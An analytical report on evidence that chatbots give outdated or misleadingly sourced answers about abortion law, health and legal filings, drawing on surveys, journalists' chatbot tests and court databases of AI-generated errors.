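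### Who asks chatbots about health and law

Many people ask chatbots about their health. Contropiano's *Se i chatbot fanno consulenza sull'aborto* (2026), an Italian report, cites OpenAI figures showing that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellbeing, though this presumably includes people who want an exercise plan. The report also describes an Italian survey of almost a thousand people in early 2026, in which 42.8% already used generative AI for their own health. Only Google was a more common source. In Britain, one person in seven uses AI for health questions instead of seeing a family doctor, according to a King's College London study described in *Chatbots incitan a las mujeres a consultar fuentes de desinformación*, an article in the Uruguayan newspaper la diaria.

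Contropiano and Salon both note that no comparable figures have been published for abortion. Plan C, the abortion-pill information group, told Salon that it had seen spikes of visitors from ChatGPT, and the directory I Need an A said such visits had grown significantly over two years. These visitors clicked through to a specialist site, so the counts leave out people who relied on the chatbot's answer alone. *Our Anti-Abortion, AI Dystopia* (2026), from the campaigning newsletter Abortion, Every Day, quotes an activist who says AI searches about abortion rose 100% in restrictive states. Without a starting figure, the percentage doesn't show how many more people were searching.

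Court records show that people without lawyers use chatbots for legal work. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counts 1,058 American cases by early June 2026 in which a court discussed improper use of generative AI in a filing. About 60% involved people representing themselves.

People also look up a law most when it has just changed, which is when a model answering without search is least likely to have the new version. Lemieux, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in Reproductive Health Information-Seeking Behaviors After the Dobbs Decision*, counted visits to Wikipedia pages. The page on *Roe v. Wade* averaged 8,942 views a day in the two weeks before the ruling and 595,871 a day in the week after. Daily views of "Abortion in Alabama" rose from 51 to 2,976. ChatGPT came out five months after the ruling, so these readers could not have asked it, but people facing a similar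 ruling today could.

### Old law or a doubtful source

In researchers' tests, ChatGPT gave outdated answers about mammograms, and two legal research tools gave outdated answers about abortion law. The researchers asked the questions themselves, so the answers didn't reach a patient or a client.

In July 2026 openDemocracy, a British news site, published an investigation that came closer to real use. Journalists invented three women: a 16-year-old, a 28-year-old in insecure work, and a mother of two who could not afford a third child. Posing as these women in three languages, they asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok the questions about abortion that people most often type into Google in Italy, Germany and Britain. Contropiano, which carried an Italian account, reports that they collected 188 answers over several weeks. No model refused to answer and none openly discouraged abortion, but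 they usually listed it second or third, after keeping the baby and adoption.

The investigation's main finding was that all four chatbots gave the women information from at least one organisation that discourages abortion and spreads false claims about reproductive health, according to la diaria. They presented it as a legitimate source, though ChatGPT and Gemini acknowledged its position. openDemocracy's *AI, Abortions and India's Cockroach Party* (2026), the newsletter that announced the findings, calls the organisation an anti-abortion counselling service.

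If the 16-year-old had been real, had called that service, and had been persuaded to wait until it was too late for an abortion, she might well have been harmed. But the harm would not have come from an outdated rule, since the service's web page could have been written the week before. Newer training text would not fix this, and neither would a web search, because chatbots find such pages by searching. The journalists sorted the answers by the type of source cited, so their results can't show how many answers stated the current law.

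Amnesty International UK's *AI abortion care* gives the cause as "generative engine optimisation", which means laying out web pages so that AI systems will cite and repeat them. In its example, a Google search on whether a woman can change her mind after taking mifepristone produced an AI summary that cited three sources, two of them centres that counsel women against abortion. UpNorthNews' *AI chatbots are spreading abortion misinformation to Wisconsinites* (2025) reports that 70% of the chatbot responses in Campaign for Accountability's test suggested the hotline of Heartbeat International, an anti-abortion network. Abortion-rights groups use similar methods, and one of them, I Need an A, encourages other activists to reword their sites as it did.

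The women in the openDemocracy test were fictional. *Gut gemeint, schlecht informiert* (Chernobylskaya, 2026) describes a similar test in Germany, but it also includes a real user, to whom ChatGPT presented a text from an anti-abortion network as if it were a study. Here too, the problem was the choice of source.

People disagree about whether chatbots should recommend anti-abortion resources. When 68 members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission about chatbots that do so, ADF, a conservative Christian legal group, called it censorship, according to InfoVaticana's *68 eurodiputados cuestionan que los chatbots remitan a webs provida* (2026). Students for Life has the opposite complaint, that ChatGPT suggested a private email account and an alternative postal address to a user asking about abortion in Alabama. It links such help to abusive men who slip pills to their partners,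 but offers no case in which a chatbot's answer led to that. Opponents and supporters of abortion can agree that Florida's limit has changed from fifteen weeks to six, even if they won't agree on which counselling service an assistant should recommend.

Some advocates treat the two faults as one. If/When/How, a legal group that supports abortion rights, and two partner organisations warn in a guide that many AI tools train on "outdated, biased, or incomplete information" and that bad information can delay care or increase legal risk. In the guide's two examples, ChatGPT recommended an anti-abortion centre to someone asking about Texas, and Gemini left out abortion pills by post when asked about a state with an abortion ban. Neither answer stated a superseded law, and the guide doesn't mention anyone who was harmed, so its warning about outdated law is plausible but unsupported.

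### Do people check?

Checking an AI tool's answer is the main way someone could avoid believing an outdated rule. In the survey of Indian law students by John and colleagues, 52.6% said they only sometimes check what an AI tool tells them, and 71.1% had received no formal training in using AI ethically. The students were a convenience sample describing their own habits, so the true share who check may be lower. Law students also know where to look up a judgment, unlike most people who ask about a tenancy or a mask rule.

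Jennifer Gassner of MSI Reproductive Choices, a charity that provides contraception and abortions, gives a much larger figure in la diaria. She says an estimated 91% of AI users don't verify what they are told. The article gives no source for the estimate, so it deserves little weight.

An outdated answer is also harder to catch than an invented one. A search for a made-up court case finds nothing, or only complaints about it, while a search for Florida's 15-week limit finds accurate news reports from 2022 and 2023 that seem to confirm it. Readers can't rely on the answer's tone either, because Meta AI gave its wrong verdicts on Indian contract law with near-total confidence.

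However, people usually consult another source after a chatbot. In the King's College survey, about a fifth of respondents said that AI had not encouraged them to seek a professional opinion, which suggests that it had encouraged many of the others. In the pilot test on state abortion law, about three-quarters of the long answers recommended a doctor or lawyer. A woman who calls a clinic on that advice will probably learn the current rule before acting on the old one.

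Moran, Simoes and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 clinicians and advocates in the north-western United States between October 2023 and January 2024 for *Investigating the Impact of Online Abortion Myths on Health Care Providers*. The interviewees described patients who arrived with false beliefs about safety, fertility and the law, and said that correcting these took up a substantial part of their time with patients. But the beliefs came mostly from social media, along with friends, family and church, and the researchers recruited only people who had already encountered misinformation in their work. The interviews are good evidence that false beliefs about abortion law reach the clinic, but weak evidence that chatbots are the source.

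### Court filings

The King's College survey also provides some direct evidence that people act on chatbot advice. About a fifth of respondents said they had given up seeking medical advice because of something a chatbot told them, though La diaria's account doesn't make clear whether that is a fifth of everyone surveyed or of those who had used AI for health. Some of them may not have needed medical advice, for example if they had a cold, and the survey, as described, doesn't distinguish outdated chatbot advice from other chatbot advice.

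The best evidence of people acting on AI answers comes from courts, because a filing is a dated public document and the judge writes down what was wrong with it. Charlotin, who teaches AI and law at HEC Paris, collects rulings on AI-generated errors in the database *AI Hallucination Cases*. He includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, with a few exceptions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

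The list grew from 129 cases from 12 countries in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, to 1,600 from 35 countries by June 2026, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The United States accounted for 1,116 of these, Canada for 173, Australia for 74 and Britain for 59. The people involved had most often used ordinary chatbots, especially ChatGPT.

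The database has a separate category for outdated advice, so readers can see how often such advice turns up. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society describes the category as covering cases that courts have since overturned. One copy of the database lists 50 rulings dated between 4 and 17 November 2025, and the table counts the faults that Charlotin recorded in them. Many filings had more than one fault.

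| Fault in the filing | Rulings (of 50) |
|---|---|
| Invented cases, rules or documents | 39 |
| Real sources misrepresented | 21 |
| False quotations | 15 |
| Repealed law | 2 |

Both filings that relied on repealed law had other faults. In *Lewis v. Eagle County Government*, a federal case in Colorado, a lawyer's filing contained four invented cases, four misrepresented ones and one reference to repealed law. The court fined the lawyer $3,000 and later added $25,000 in costs. The second filing came from a person without a lawyer, in a dispute with Québec's minister for social solidarity before an administrative tribunal. It misquoted and misrepresented legal rules and relied on a repealed one. The database records no sanction in that case.

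*Lewis* comes closest to showing that an outdated answer caused harm, but the court inferred that the lawyer had used AI, and the database names no tool. The repealed law could have come from an old brief on the lawyer's own computer. Even if a chatbot supplied it, the court would probably have sanctioned the lawyer for the invented cases alone, so the repealed law may not have affected the $28,000 sanction.

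Two of the fifty cases (4%) involved outdated law. If that fortnight was typical, about 64 of the 1,600 cases would too, but with only two examples the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. The fifty cases also came from consecutive dates and were not a random sample.

The count is probably too low for another reason. Lawyers cited repealed statutes and overruled cases long before chatbots existed, so a judge who finds one in a brief has no reason to suspect AI, as they would with an invented case. Most of the outdated law that chatbots have put into filings may therefore never enter a database of AI errors.

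The word "hallucination" can also hide the difference between outdated law and invented law. The guidance for judges in England and Wales defines AI hallucinations as "incorrect or misleading results", according to Lee's *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*. Under that definition, citing a repealed statute counts as the same kind of error as citing a made-up one. Anyone who uses a count of "hallucination cases" to measure errors from outdated law, or the reverse, will get the wrong number.

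In 32 of the 50 rulings, the database records only a warning or no sanction. One American litigant paid $100 and had a filing struck out, a New York lawyer received a public censure, and a British tribunal referred a lawyer to the profession's regulator. Colombia's Supreme Court quashed an order because the judge who wrote it had apparently relied on AI and included false quotations. French courts have begun to see the same errors but had imposed no sanction by March 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *The Risks of Hallucinations and Misuse of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's briefing. These penalties are documented harm from AI answers, but almost all of them resulted from invented or distorted material, not outdated law. *Mata v. Avianca*, for example, involved ten invented cases, and the database lists no outdated law for it.

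### The Louisiana resident

The most concrete example that abortion-rights advocates use is hypothetical. In August 2026, Kelly Baden of the Guttmacher Institute told Salon that a Louisiana resident could miss the six-week limit in Florida or Georgia because of an AI model's wrong answer, and would then have to travel much further and pay more. She did not report that this had happened to anyone, or specify that the wrong information would be out of date.

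An outdated answer could produce this result. A model with a 2023 cutoff might well give Florida's old limit of 15 weeks. Suppose the woman is five weeks pregnant, reads that she has until week 15, and saves up for the journey. If she travels in week eight, she will be two weeks past the current limit.

If a model gives a woman an outdated abortion limit that is later than the current one, whether the error harms her depends on when she calls the clinic. If she calls in week five to book for week eight, the receptionist will tell her about the six-week limit, and she may still have a few days to get there. If she waits until week seven to call, she has already missed it. An outdated limit that is too early might instead persuade her that she has no time left when she does.

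She would also have options besides travel. Women in every state receive pills by post, according to Rebecca Nall of I Need an A, and the number of medication abortions in Missouri, another state with a strict law, has quadrupled since 2023. If she missed Florida's limit, she might still get an abortion, but she could have to take a legal risk she had hoped to avoid. All of this makes the harm plausible and gives it a fairly clear mechanism, but the example is still an illustration, not a documented case.

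### Worse than what?

The fifth premise is a comparison between what happened and what would have happened without the chatbot, and the alternative is often poor too. Lemieux and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 45% of the American public did not know whether medication abortion was legal in their state, so someone who asked a friend instead would have a good chance of asking a person who didn't know.

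This 45% is not comparable to the 34% of long answers that contained something false or misleading in the pilot test of state law. The 45% is the share of people who were unsure of one fact, whereas the pilot counted answers with any errors, some of which might go unnoticed or concern information the reader doesn't need.

A woman who doesn't know whether abortion pills are legal in her state has a reason to ring a clinic or a helpline. If a chatbot wrongly tells her they are legal, she has less reason to check and could break the law without knowing it, so she would have been better off with no answer. But uncertainty can also stop people from doing anything, and then even an outdated answer may help if it names a directory or tells them to talk to a doctor.

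An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could ask a few thousand people what their state allows, have a random half use a chatbot and the other half their usual sources, and then ask again. If they also saved the chatbots' answers, they could distinguish people who read an outdated law from people who read an invented one. The comparison would show whether a chatbot leaves people better or worse informed than the web, social media and their friends do, but not what people did next.

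### Old answers that did no damage

Some outdated answers have turned out to be harmless. ChatGPT gave its advice on mammograms to researchers who already knew it was wrong. An answer that bases a Pennsylvanian's right to an abortion on *Roe* is wrong about the law but gives roughly the correct week limit. The database records no loss to the Québec litigant who relied on a repealed rule, although the tribunal may have taken the argument less seriously.

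Following an old rule that is stricter than the new one often does little harm, as with the chemist in Seoul's unnecessary declaration to *Science*. It does more harm when being careful hurts other people. The manager in Ohio who cancels a lawful internship because an assistant told him that all diversity programmes are now illegal has wronged the students who would have had a place, though that answer overstates the new law rather than repeating the old one.

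The harm from outdated answers about pandemic rules is harder to judge. Suppose that in early 2023 an assistant with a 2021 cutoff told a warehouse worker with COVID-19 to isolate for ten days, when the CDC had cut the period to five. If he followed the advice, he might have lost several days' pay, but his colleagues would have been a little less likely to catch the virus, especially if he would otherwise have come back without a mask.
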